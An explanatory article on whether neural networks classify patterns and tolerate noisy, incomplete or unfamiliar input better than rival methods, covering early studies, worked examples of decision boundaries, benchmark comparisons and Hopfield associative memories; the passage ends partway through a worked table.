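# Pattern classification and tolerance of abnormal input as claimed advantages of neural networks

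## What was claimed, and what counts as an abnormal input

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple processors, called units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which engineers set by training the network on examples. A conventional program instead follows instructions written by a programmer. From the 1980s on, researchers recommended neural networks over hand-written programs because, they claimed, networks were good at pattern classification, which means assigning an input, such as an image or a sound, to one of a fixed set of classes. They also claimed that networks coped with abnormal input, meaning any input that differs from clean training examples because it is noisy, incomplete or odd.

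### Units, weights and training

In a neural network that reads handwritten digits, the input might be the 256 brightness values in a 16 by 16 scan of a digit. The input units pass these values to one or more layers of hidden units, which pass their own values to ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value.

Every connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. In the oldest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, the unit outputs 1 if

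w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > u

and 0 otherwise, where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and u is a threshold. Later designs mostly replace this abrupt step with a smooth curve. Since all the units compute much the same function, the difference between a network that reads digits and one of the same design that reads letters lies mainly in the weights.

The *Neural Network Study* (1989) by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gives a minimal example of training. A single unit must switch a light on when its two inputs add up to more than 0.5, and leave it off otherwise. On the first trial the light is on although the sum is below 0.5, so a teacher changes the weights and the threshold. The teacher overcorrects, and on the second trial the light stays off when it should be on. After one more adjustment, the unit gets the next two trials right. On a graph with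 one input on each axis, the trained unit separates "on" from "off" along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. That line is its decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The digit reader's input space has 256 dimensions, and its hidden units let the boundary bend.

Nobody could adjust the weights of a digit reader by hand, so an algorithm called backpropagation does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an introduction to the movement that models the mind with neural networks, explains the process. Training starts from random weights. For each example, the algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. This typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds.

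Particular people wrote the example digits with particular pens, and a particular scanner recorded them. The training distribution is the set of probabilities that describes this source: how often each digit appears, in which shapes, at what slant, and with how much dirt on the paper. Developers usually hold back some examples from the same source and test the network on those. A good score is evidence of generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data, but only for cases from that source. Jain, Mao and Mohiuddin warned in a 1996 tutorial for the magazine *Computer* that a network with too few training patterns may fit those patterns well and still do badly on new ones, even when those come from the same distribution.

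### The wording of the claim

The tolerance of networks is usually called graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually, rather than failing suddenly, as inputs worsen or parts of the network break. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noisy input and the destruction of units leave a network's response "still appropriate, though somewhat less accurate". In a classical computer, by contrast, noise or lost circuitry typically causes catastrophic failure. Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, whose work in the 1980s did much to revive the field, similarly wrote that a model's retrieval of patterns "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage" (quoted in Coyne, *Imperfect patterns*, 2023).

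Both statements combine two different cases, a bad input to a working network and a good input to a damaged one. The sentence Coyne quotes is also the narrower of the two, because it describes how one model retrieves stored patterns and does not cover classification or networks in general.

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) gives the clearest reasoning about degraded input. It compares a small network memory of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, with an ordinary computer memory that works through an index, a list of which records have which property. The index works well until the query contains an error, which sends the lookup to the wrong list. McClelland and colleagues granted that programmers could build in ways to recover, but thought that these led to an explosion in the number of combinations to check. In their network,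 a partly wrong query still activates the best-matching memory most strongly, without an added error-recovery scheme. This holds only if the errors do not make the query "point to the wrong memory", a condition that later summaries of the claim tend to drop. The network's tolerance therefore ends where the corrupted query matches some other memory better than the one intended.

*An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets* (Lippmann, 1987) discusses robustness to a wrong assumption about the training distribution, which is different from tolerance of abnormal input. Lippmann compared the training procedure of the perceptron, a simple early network, with a classical statistical classifier that assumes each class of inputs follows a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The perceptron procedure makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions and concentrates on the errors that occur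 where the classes overlap. Lippmann wrote that it "may thus be more robust" when the inputs are heavily skewed, while the Gaussian classifier is more appropriate when its assumption holds. This argument gives no reason to expect the perceptron to do better on a smudged digit or a digit from a new scanner.

Jain and colleagues' tutorial lists eight desirable characteristics of the human brain, among them learning, generalisation, adaptivity, fault tolerance and low energy use. They write only that people hope artificial networks will share some of these, which is a more careful claim than the tutorial's reputation as a list of advantages suggests. Tolerance of noisy or incomplete input is not a separate item on the list. It has to be inferred from generalisation, fault tolerance or the brain's use of context, and each of these would support a different version of it.

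The main alternative to neural networks was the hand-written program, especially the expert system, whose developers interviewed or watched a human expert and wrote down the expert's rules. These rules were brittle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline, which excludes albino tigers. A rule that defines the digit 7 as a horizontal stroke joined to a slanting one similarly fails when a writer adds a bar across the stem. Jain and colleagues wrote of conventional approaches that "none is flexible enough to perform well outside its domain".

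Comparing networks only with rule programs leaves out statistical classifiers, such as Lippmann's Gaussian classifier, which also estimate their settings from training data and give graded scores instead of applying rigid rules. If a network outperforms a rule program on crossed sevens, the advantage may come from learning from examples rather than from anything specific to neural networks.

### The DARPA study and Feynman's questions

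DARPA commissioned its study in 1987, when some 2,000 people attended a single summer meeting on neural networks and the press wrote of "thinking computers". The study's panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer who directed the study and a pioneer of trainable units, complained in the report's overview of hype and extravagant claims. He wrote that networks had yet to show that they could solve important problems "in a unique and superior way". The physicist Richard Feynman spoke to the participants and gave them three questions that they repeated throughout the study: "What good are neural networks?", "How do you know that?", and what other techniques would do the same job, and how well.

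The panels said networks were useful mainly because people could train them. They illustrated this with a vision system that has to find a cat in a backyard. With conventional methods, specialists collect data, analyse it and develop an algorithm for cats, and if the target changes to a mouse, they must start again. Neural network designers claim they can retrain the same network on mice. But DARPA declined to conclude that networks would save effort, because too little was known about how training time would grow on large, real problems, and designing a network might take as long as designing an algorithm.

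There was little evidence for these advantages. The panels surveyed 77 applications and examined 11 of them closely. Four of the 11 were in use: a system for judging loan risks, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a 100-word vocabulary, and a single-unit device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. Pattern classification had perhaps received more effort than any other type of problem, and three of the classifiers were reported with accuracy figures or a direct comparison.

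- A reader of handwritten Japanese kanji recognised about 2,500 characters with better than 92% accuracy. DARPA compared this with the average Japanese reader, who knows between 1,800 and 3,000 characters. That is a comparison of vocabulary, and it leaves open how accurate a person, or another program, would have been on the same handwriting.
- A sonar network learned to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor. Its developers trained it on 104 sonar returns and tested it on another 104, of which it classified 90% correctly. DARPA judged that this compared favourably with human operators and with conventional classifiers.
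- A vowel classifier, which Lippmann developed, worked on about 330 examples of ten vowels from 67 speakers, half for training and half for testing. Its error rate equalled that of the best conventional classifier.

The vowel result, a tie, is the most informative of these because it directly answers Feynman's last question. The test used new cases from the same collection of recordings, so it suits the claim about pattern classification, but it does not show how well the methods handle speech with added noise or from a different microphone.

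One demonstration did involve abnormal input. A network based on Stephen Grossberg's model of visual perception filled in the outline of a tank in a laser-radar image where two trees and other noise hid part of the tank. The network was slow and needed 400,000 units. DARPA presented it as an illustration of work in progress and gave no error rate.

The panels said that work on noise in general remained to be done. The existing theory of training covered networks of modest size, and how the robustness of large networks varies with the signal-to-noise ratio was among the questions that "need to be explored". The panels also called for performance criteria and for proof on realistic data. They were similarly tentative about hardware faults, saying that massive parallelism suggested that networks should be fault tolerant. The study's glossary separates two ideas that the slogans had combined.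 It defines graceful degradation only as gradual decline when units are destroyed, and puts tolerance of partial or erroneous input under associative memory. The panel on theory likewise listed generalisation to unseen data, insensitivity to irrelevant variation in the input, and tolerance of damaged components as three separate questions about any network.

### Six kinds of abnormal input, and damage

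The digit reader shows why such distinctions are needed. A digit with part rubbed out is an incomplete copy of something familiar, and what remains may or may not be enough to identify it. A 7 that has lost the tip of its stem is still plainly a 7, but an 8 that has lost its left edge looks like a 3, and no method can recover the writer's intention from that image alone. McClelland and colleagues attached this limit to their own claim. Repairing such inputs is called pattern completion, which means restoring a stored pattern from a partial or corrupted copy. Networks that serve as memories, such as the Hopfield network, do this directly, while a classifier only has to name the class.

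Dust on the scanner glass adds specks to an image at random. Some specks raise the weighted sum at each unit and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. Someone who wants to deceive the network can put the same number of specks where the network's weights make them all shift the sum in the same direction. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly in a way chosen to make the model err. Testing the network a thousand times with random specks therefore shows how much harm specks typically do, but very little about the worst harm that the same number could do.

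Unfamiliar handwriting may involve no dirt or damage, and whether it counts as abnormal depends on the training distribution. If the training digits came from thousands of writers, one more writer is an ordinary new case, the kind that held-out examples test. If they all came from writers who leave their sevens uncrossed, a crossed seven is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a source other than the training distribution. Likewise, if a developer adds speckled digits to the training set, specks become part of the training distribution, and a later test on speckled digits uses familiar material.

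A new scanner may make every image slightly darker or blurrier. Each digit may still be legible and complete, but all the images now differ from the training data. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Jain and colleagues report an early instance from a 1992 conference that tested more than 40 character-recognition systems on a common database. The best systems got above 98% of digits right and 96% of capitals, but only 87% of lower-case letters. Jain and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to test data that differed significantly from the training data, and also to errors in the answer key. These scores are for different sets of characters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the shift, but the explanation shows that specialists were aware of the problem by then.

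Finally, the scanner may pick up a letter B or a photograph of a cat, for which none of the ten possible answers is right. A network that always reports its highest output will still name a digit. This is called forced choice, because the classifier must name one of its known classes whatever it receives. Tolerance can do harm here, because training the network to accept many distorted shapes as an 8 enlarges the region of inputs on the "8" side of the decision boundary, and a B may well fall inside it. The better response is rejection, which means declining to classify an input because it is ambiguous, like the half-erased 8, or unfamiliar, like the cat. Catching unfamiliar inputs requires novelty detection, which judges whether an input resembles the training data at all. Recent work calls this out-of-distribution detection. The ordinary feed-forward classifier had no such check, but some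 early designs had a version of it. In the adaptive resonance networks that Jain and colleagues describe, an input joins an existing category only if it is similar enough to the stored prototype, by a standard that the user sets. If it matches none and no spare unit is free, the network gives no response.

Damage to the network itself is a separate category from abnormal input. If a memory fault wipes out some of the digit reader's weights, it may misread even a perfect digit. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (1989), Carter, Rudolph and Nucci noted that authors often cited fault tolerance as an "inherent property" of neural networks, then tested the idea on a network modelled on the cerebellum. Increasing the network's degree of generalisation made it less sensitive to the loss of weights, but more sensitive to faults that left weights stuck at an extreme value.

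## Pattern classification: how networks do it and whether they did it better

The position of a network's decision boundary determines which new cases the network gets right and how much an input can change before the answer changes. The light-switch unit's boundary is a single straight line, and larger networks combine many such lines.

### From a weighted sum to a decision boundary

Consider a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and 1, and a threshold of 4. It outputs 1 when

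2x₁ + x₂ > 4

and 0 otherwise. The input (2, 1) gives a total of 5, so the output is 1. The input (1, 1) gives 3, so the output is 0. The points where the total is exactly 4 form a straight line through (2, 0) and (0, 4), and this line is the decision boundary. Raising the threshold to 6 moves the line outwards without turning it, while changing one weight relative to the other tilts it. Training a single unit therefore amounts to sliding and turning a line until the two classes fall on opposite sides. With three inputs the boundary is a flat plane, and with more it is the equivalent flat surface, which mathematicians call a hyperplane.

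The same arithmetic shows how much error the unit tolerates. The input (2, 1) exceeds the threshold by 1. Reading x₁ too low by 0.5 uses up that whole margin, because the weight of 2 doubles the error, whereas x₂ could be almost 1 too low without changing the answer. The input (5, 5) has a total of 15, so its x₁ could be nearly 5.5 too low. If x₁ rises by 1 for every 2 that x₂ falls, the total stays the same, however large the errors are. The unit's tolerance therefore depends on the input's distance from the boundary and on the direction of the error.

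The line also extends indefinitely, so the unit outputs 1 for (1000, 1000) just as it does for (2, 1), even if no training example had values near 1000.

### Exclusive-or and the hidden layer

No straight line can separate the two classes in the exclusive-or problem, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold u would have to meet four conditions:

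- For (0, 0) to give 0, u must be at least 0.
- For (1, 0) to give 1, w₁ must be greater than u.
- For (0, 1) to give 1, w₂ must be greater than u.
- For (1, 1) to give 0, w₁ + w₂ must be no greater than u.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2u. Since u is not negative, 2u is at least u, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than u, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

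Two hidden units solve the problem. Hidden unit A outputs 1 if at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and hidden unit B outputs 1 if both are on (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5). The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

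On a graph, the hidden units A and B each define a line, and the output is 1 in the strip between the two. Equivalently, the hidden layer redescribes the inputs so that (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are opposite corners of a square, have the same description, A on and B off. One line can separate that description from the other two.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used exclusive-or to illustrate the weakness of the perceptron. Lippmann pointed out that similar arrangements may arise in practical problems such as speech recognition, when the inputs are the resonant frequencies of the voice. Any class with two separate forms can cause the same trouble. For example, some other digit may lie between crossed and uncrossed sevens in the input space.

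Lippmann (1988), in *Neural Network Classifiers for Speech Recognition*, described how adding layers changes the regions a network can form when its units use an abrupt step. A network without hidden units divides the input space in two. One hidden layer typically gives a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and two hidden layers with enough units can form regions as complicated as any classification method requires. In one simple example, one class filled a circle and the other surrounded it. A network with eight hidden units and random starting weights had formed a roughly circular region after 200 training examples.

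By the early 1990s several mathematical studies had shown that networks with hidden layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Hutton, in *Using Statistics to Assess the Performance of Neural Network Classifiers* (1992), found it "hard to imagine how a classical classifier could do better than that". But these theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that backpropagation will find them or that a few hundred examples are enough to distinguish the right boundary from the many others that fit them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the class of the most similar stored training example, can also form very irregular boundaries, so this flexibility is not unique to networks.

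### Shared weights and small displacements

Nothing in the structure of a network of this kind reflects which pixels are neighbours. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the right changes almost every input value along its edges, and a network trained to recognise the original may need separate training on the shifted version. The neocognitron, which the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima proposed in 1979, was an early remedy. It alternates units that detect small features, such as edges, with units that respond if one of those features appears anywhere within a small area.

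Convolutional networks use the same alternation and learn the feature detectors by backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read zip codes. The 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit sits in a blank frame of 28 by 28 pixels. The first hidden layer contains four grids, called feature maps, of 576 units each. Each unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units in a feature map share the same 26 weights, so the map detects a single feature in every part of the image. If the digit moves one pixel to the right, the pattern in the feature map moves one place to the right but does not otherwise change.

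The next layer reduces the effect of the movement by averaging each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring units into one value. In a single row with blocks of two, for example, a feature at position 3 gives the feature map 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which averages to 0, 0.5, 0. If the feature moves right to position 4, the averages stay the same. If it moves left to position 2, they become 0.5, 0, 0. Averaging therefore removes the effect of some one-pixel shifts but not others. Real strokes usually activate several neighbouring units, which makes the change more gradual. A second pair of layers repeats the process on a coarser scale, where the exact position of a feature matters less.

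The tolerance of displacement therefore comes from the design of the connections, which Le Cun and colleagues based on their knowledge of shapes. It covers only small shifts and distortions. Before the network received an image, other software had found the zip code, separated the digits, removed stray marks and scaled each digit to a standard size, so the network never had to handle the largest displacements or many of the stray marks.

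Sharing weights also reduces the number of values the network has to learn. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. This gives it less freedom to fit chance features of the training examples, so Le Cun and colleagues expected it to generalise better.

### Outputs as class probabilities

The digit reader's output values show more than which digit scored highest. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gives short proofs that, under certain conditions, each output approximates the probability that the input belongs to that unit's class.

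The argument runs as follows. During training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, and training reduces the average squared difference between outputs and targets. Imagine an ambiguous scan, somewhere between a 3 and an 8, and suppose that 60% of the scans that look exactly like it are 8s. The network must give the same output, y, for all of them. In 60% of these cases the target for the "8" unit is 1, and in the rest it is 0. If p stands for the 60%, the average squared error is

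p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the network. The other falls to its minimum of zero when y = p, so the best output is 0.6. An output of 1 would raise the average error from 0.24 to 0.4. Richard and Lippmann proved that the best output is also p for cross-entropy, another common measure of error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. An output of 0.6 may therefore be a correct result of overlap between two classes rather than a sign of poor training.

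Training minimises this error averaged over all inputs, and each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training distribution. Frequent inputs strongly affect the weights, rare ones affect them very little, and inputs that the source never produces have no effect. The proof does not restrict the network's output for these last inputs.

Richard and Lippmann also tested three types of network in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. The problems had one input and two or three classes, with 4,000 training examples per class. All three types estimated the probabilities well where examples were plentiful and worst where they were rare. In the sparse regions, networks built from polynomials behaved erratically. The outputs of radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, fell to zero whatever the true probability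 was. Ordinary multilayer networks did best there, but at least one of the test problems suited them. Its three classes followed bell curves of equal width, so the true probability of an outermost class approached 1 far from the data, and a saturated output unit also tends to give a value near 1.

Good estimates also require enough hidden units and enough training examples. The estimates became visibly worse when Richard and Lippmann cut the hidden units from 24 to 4 or the examples to 1,000 per class. The outputs for an input should add up to one, so a sum far from one shows that the estimates are bad. They can still be bad when the sum is close to one, because a network can divide the total wrongly between the classes.

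A network's outputs are easy to correct when some classes are more or less common in use than in training, as long as the developer knows about the change and the members of each class look the same as before. Richard and Lippmann's remedy is to divide each output by the frequency of its class in training and multiply by its frequency in use. In Hutton's example, a medical test is right 95% of the time both for people with a disease and for people without it, and 1% of the population has the disease. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of sick and healthy people and gives someone an output of 0.95 for "sick". Dividing by 0.5 and multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.019. For "healthy", dividing 0.05 by 0.5 and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.099. Rescaling the two results to add up to one gives a probability of disease of only about 16%. The correction would fail if the disease had begun to produce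 different symptoms.

A system can also use class probabilities to reject inputs, passing an input to a person if no class has a high enough probability. Richard and Lippmann suggest this for reading the amounts on cheques, where a mistake costs more than having a person check. The rule suits ambiguous inputs but can't be relied on for unfamiliar ones, because the network's outputs for them may be high without justification.

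### Networks against rival classifiers

Statistical methods can also estimate class probabilities and form curved boundaries, so only direct comparisons can show whether networks classified better. R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski ran one in 1988 with the sonar classifier that DARPA's panels later cited. The task was to tell a metal cylinder from a rock of roughly the same shape. Each of the 208 echoes consisted of 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands. On the test DARPA described, a network with 12 hidden units got 90.4% right and a network with none got 73.1%, so the hidden layer helped. For that test, Gorman and Sejnowski had made sure the training and test echoes covered the same range of angles to the target. When they divided the echoes at random instead, the 12-unit network averaged 84.7%.

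A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 82.7% on the same data, so the network's lead was between 2 and 8 percentage points, depending on which of its scores is used. Three trained people who listened to the signals got between 88% and 97% right, although they may have heard information missing from the 60 numbers. DARPA's judgement that the network compared favourably with human operators seems generous given those figures. Because every echo came from the same few objects, a high score does not show that the network could recognise other cylinders on another stretch of sea floor.

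Lippmann's speech experiments put networks and conventional methods on a more equal footing. The digit task used seven spoken English digits from 16 talkers. Lippmann trained and tested each classifier separately for each talker, with 70 training words and 112 test words, and described every word by 22 numbers taken from its sound spectrum. The vowel task was the one DARPA reported as a tie. It used two resonant frequencies per vowel, with 338 examples for training and 333 for testing. The error rates were:

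| Classifier | Spoken digits | Vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Gaussian | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Network with no hidden layer | 14.4% | – |
| Best network with one hidden layer | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| Best network with two hidden layers | 7.7% | – |
| Feature map network | – | 22.8% |

Lippmann correctly says in his summary that the networks performed better than Gaussian classifiers on the digits, but the nearest-neighbour method, which needs almost no training, had the lowest error on both tasks. On the vowels, it classified about six more of the 333 examples correctly than the network with a hidden layer did, too few to mean much. The feature map network, which first groups the examples without using their labels, had the highest vowel error but needed fewer than 50 labelled examples. The network trained with backpropagation needed 50,000 presentations of the same 338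 examples.

The network with the weakest digit score, 14.4%, must have fallen short mostly because of how it learned its weights. Lippmann attributed the score to the inability of a network without hidden units to form complex regions, but the Gaussian classifier in this test also drew only flat boundaries. Lippmann noted that a network without hidden units could implement that classifier exactly, so such a network could reach 8.7% with weights calculated by the statistical method. For two of the 16 talkers, training had still not met Lippmann's target after 100,000 presentations.

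Lee and Lippmann (1989), in *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers*, extended the comparison to eight classifiers and added two artificial problems to the speech tasks. Error rates were statistically equivalent on almost every task. But the Gaussian classifier failed on a problem whose classes occupied separate patches, because it could not form two patches for one class. A decision tree, which classifies an input by testing one measurement at a time, did badly on the spoken digits because the tree built from ten training examples per digit was so small that it left out some of the measurements.

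The practical differences between the methods were much larger. Training times varied by factors of thousands, with nearest neighbour the fastest and backpropagation often among the slowest. Nearest neighbour needed the most memory, however, and the decision tree was by far the quickest to classify a new input. Lee and Lippmann concluded that these differences should often matter more than error rate when choosing a classifier. They complained that neural network researchers had focused too much on backpropagation and too little on the alternatives.

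Reading zip codes was a harder and more useful problem. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) combined classical techniques with a neural network and reported that the system compared favourably with other leading recognisers. Its first layers had fixed connections chosen by hand. The following year's convolutional network learned all its weights from the images, although its designers still decided which connections existed.

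Le Cun and colleagues trained their network on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and on 2,549 printed digits. They tested it on 2,007 other handwritten digits and on 700 printed ones in fonts that were not in the training set. The overall error rate was 3.4%. All the errors were on handwriting, so the error rate for handwritten digits was about 4.6%.

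A post office would rather have a person check a doubtful digit than send a letter to the wrong town, so Le Cun and colleagues measured how many digits the network had to reject to bring its error rate down to 1%. They accepted an answer only if the highest output was above one cut-off, the second-highest was below another, and the gap between them exceeded a third cut-off. The network had to reject 5.7% of the digits in the whole test set and 9% of the handwritten ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the cut-offs using results on the test set itself.

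About half of the remaining errors came from faulty segmentation, where earlier software had cut a digit badly or left part of it behind. Another quarter were wrong labels in the answer key, so the network may have been right. Some of the rest were ambiguous even to people. Le Cun and colleagues also show a set of oddly drawn digits that the network read correctly although they were "quite unlike anything in the training set". These examples are striking, but they were selected, and there is no count of how many such digits the network misread.

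The report on the convolutional network described its results as apparently at the state of the art but included no test of a rival method on the same digits. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, later compared methods on a larger collection, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A combination of several convolutional networks had the lowest error, 0.7%, compared with 5.0% for nearest neighbour on the raw images. But a support vector machine, a statistical method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, reached 0.8% when it also trained on shifted copies of the digits, which gave it information about displacement similar to what was built into the convolutional networks.

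Digits and speech might have suited networks unusually well or unusually badly. King, Feng and Sutherland (1995), in *StatLog*, reported a wider comparison on 12 large data sets: five of images, three from medicine, and two each from engineering and finance. They compared two kinds of neural network, eight statistical methods and seven symbolic learning programs, which derive rules or decision trees from examples. Which method did best "depended critically on the data set". Symbolic learning tended to do well on tables with many yes-or-no or categorical columns and on data with very lopsided distributions and extreme values.

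This is stronger evidence against a general advantage for networks than any single contest, because it covers problems that were not chosen to favour networks. The individual rankings are less reliable. *Statlog Datasets*, an online collection of results on these and other data, warns that many of the scores, including StatLog's own, are single numbers without a standard deviation. Splitting the same data differently can change a classifier's score by several percentage points, often more than the gap between neighbouring places in a ranking.

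Researchers also commonly introduced a bias by tuning their systems on the test data. As training continues, a network's error on the training examples usually keeps falling, while its error on new examples falls and then rises as the network begins to fit chance features of the training set. Hutton considered it an advantage of networks that developers could watch the error on a test set and stop when it was lowest. Many statistical methods calculate their answer in one pass, so they can't be stopped early. But if the same test set also supplies the published score, that score tends to overstate the network's accuracy, and Hutton conceded that the procedure seemed somewhat unfair. Lee and Lippmann similarly used their test data to choose the size of every classifier. Researchers now usually keep three sets, one for training, one for such choices and one for the final score. Hutton found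 no general agreement on whether networks or classical methods were better, and adopted the working assumption that the two were about equal on the training data.

### Images, speech and tables after 2012

Neural networks first clearly outperformed other methods at classifying images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million examples. The network missed the right class 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the best rival, which used hand-designed image features. In the speech and digit tests of the 1980s and 1990s, the leading methods had usually differed by no more than a few percentage points.

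The network was similar to the zip-code reader but much larger. Both used shared local weights and were trained by backpropagation. The main differences were the number of training examples and the computing power, along with some improvements in training. Neural networks soon became the dominant method in speech recognition as well. By 2025 the leading systems for both images and speech were all neural networks, and the comparisons that still mattered were between different network designs.

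Neural networks did not have the same advantage on tables of data, such as medical records or loan applications. A network for images gains much of its advantage from a design that treats neighbouring pixels as related and a shape as the same wherever it appears. The columns of a table have no such order, and moving a number from "age" to "income" changes its meaning. Decision trees suit tables because they examine one column at a time, and combining many trees corrects the crudeness of a single one. *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014) compared 179 classifiers on 121 data sets, most of them tables. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, had the best average result, closely followed by support vector machines.

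Tree-based methods kept their lead on tables of data for years after networks had won on images. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux reported that these methods still beat deep networks on tables with around 10,000 rows, and that uninformative columns reduced the networks' accuracy more. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes in a new table's labelled rows and classifies the unlabelled ones without further training, and on tables of up to 10,000 rows it was more accurate than carefully tuned tree methods. Results on ordinary held-out rows were more mixed in TabArena, a public benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched the same year. Pretrained networks such as TabPFN excelled on the smaller tables. Other networks had caught up with boosted trees, which add trees one after another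 to correct earlier errors, but only when developers allowed them more computing time and combined several networks into one classifier.

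## Restoring incomplete and corrupted patterns

Networks built for pattern completion are called associative memories. Given part of an item, or a version with errors, they should return the complete and correct item. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

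Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, notes that Amari, Anderson, Kohonen and Little worked on network memories in the 1970s. The physicist John Hopfield later showed that recall in such a network can work like a physical system settling into a low-energy state.

### Storage, updating and energy

In a Hopfield network, every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself. In the version most textbooks use, each unit has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of values across all the units. For a black-and-white image, each unit could stand for one pixel.

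Storing memories requires no gradual training. If a, b and so on are the memories, the weight between units i and j is

wᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + …

Each memory therefore adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that memory, and subtracts 1 if their values differ. The weight is the same in both directions.

To recall a memory, the user sets the units to match a partial or corrupted pattern, called the probe. The units then update one at a time. Each adds up the weighted values of the other units and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Updating continues until no unit changes.

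Suppose the probe is memory a with a few errors. The part of the weights that came from a makes each correct unit push the others towards their values in a, and each wrong unit push them the opposite way. The correct units outnumber the wrong ones, so the net push is towards a. The other memories also contribute to the weights. If they are unrelated to a, their contributions act like random noise, which physicists call crosstalk. A unit takes the wrong value when the crosstalk opposes the push from a and is stronger.

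Hopfield's energy function makes it possible to follow the whole network at once. With s for the current values, the energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum covers all pairs of different units, in both orders. When a unit changes its value because its total, h, has the opposite sign, the energy falls by twice the size of h. The energy can never rise, and the network has a finite number of states, so updating must eventually stop. It stops at a local minimum, a state from which no single change would lower the energy. The storage rule normally puts the memories at such minima, as long as there are not too many of them. The probes that lead to a particular memory form its basin of attraction, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley drains to the same lake.

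Falling energy guarantees that the network stops, but it may stop at the wrong memory or at a state that was never stored. Dehghani also notes that the guarantee depends on equal weights in both directions between each pair of units and on updating one unit at a time. If all the units update together, the network may alternate between two states forever.

### An example with eight units

For example, a network might have eight units and two memories, A = (++++−−−−) and B = (+−+−+−+−). Units 1 and 3 have the same value in both memories, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 = 2. Units 1 and 2 agree in A but differ in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Unit 1 differs from units 6 and 8 in both memories, so its weight to each is −1 − 1 = −2. Its other weights are all zero.

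When the network starts from A with its first unit flipped, (−+++−−−−), and updates its units in order, unit 1 receives 2 from each of units 3, 6 and 8. For units 6 and 8, this is a weight of −2 times a value of −1. The total of 6 changes unit 1 to +, which restores A. Each of the other units has a total of 6 or −6, with the same sign as its current value, so nothing else changes. The energy falls from −12 to −24.

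The probe (++−−++−−) has nothing to do with either memory. It matches A in four places out of eight and B in four places out of eight, as a series of coin tosses would on average. The same updating procedure gives:

| Unit | Total | State after updating | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | ++−−++−− | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | −+−−++−− | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | −−−−++−− | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | Same sign as current value | −−−−++−− | 0 |
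| 7 | 6 | −−−−+++− | −12 |
| 8 | 6 | −−−−++++ | −24 |

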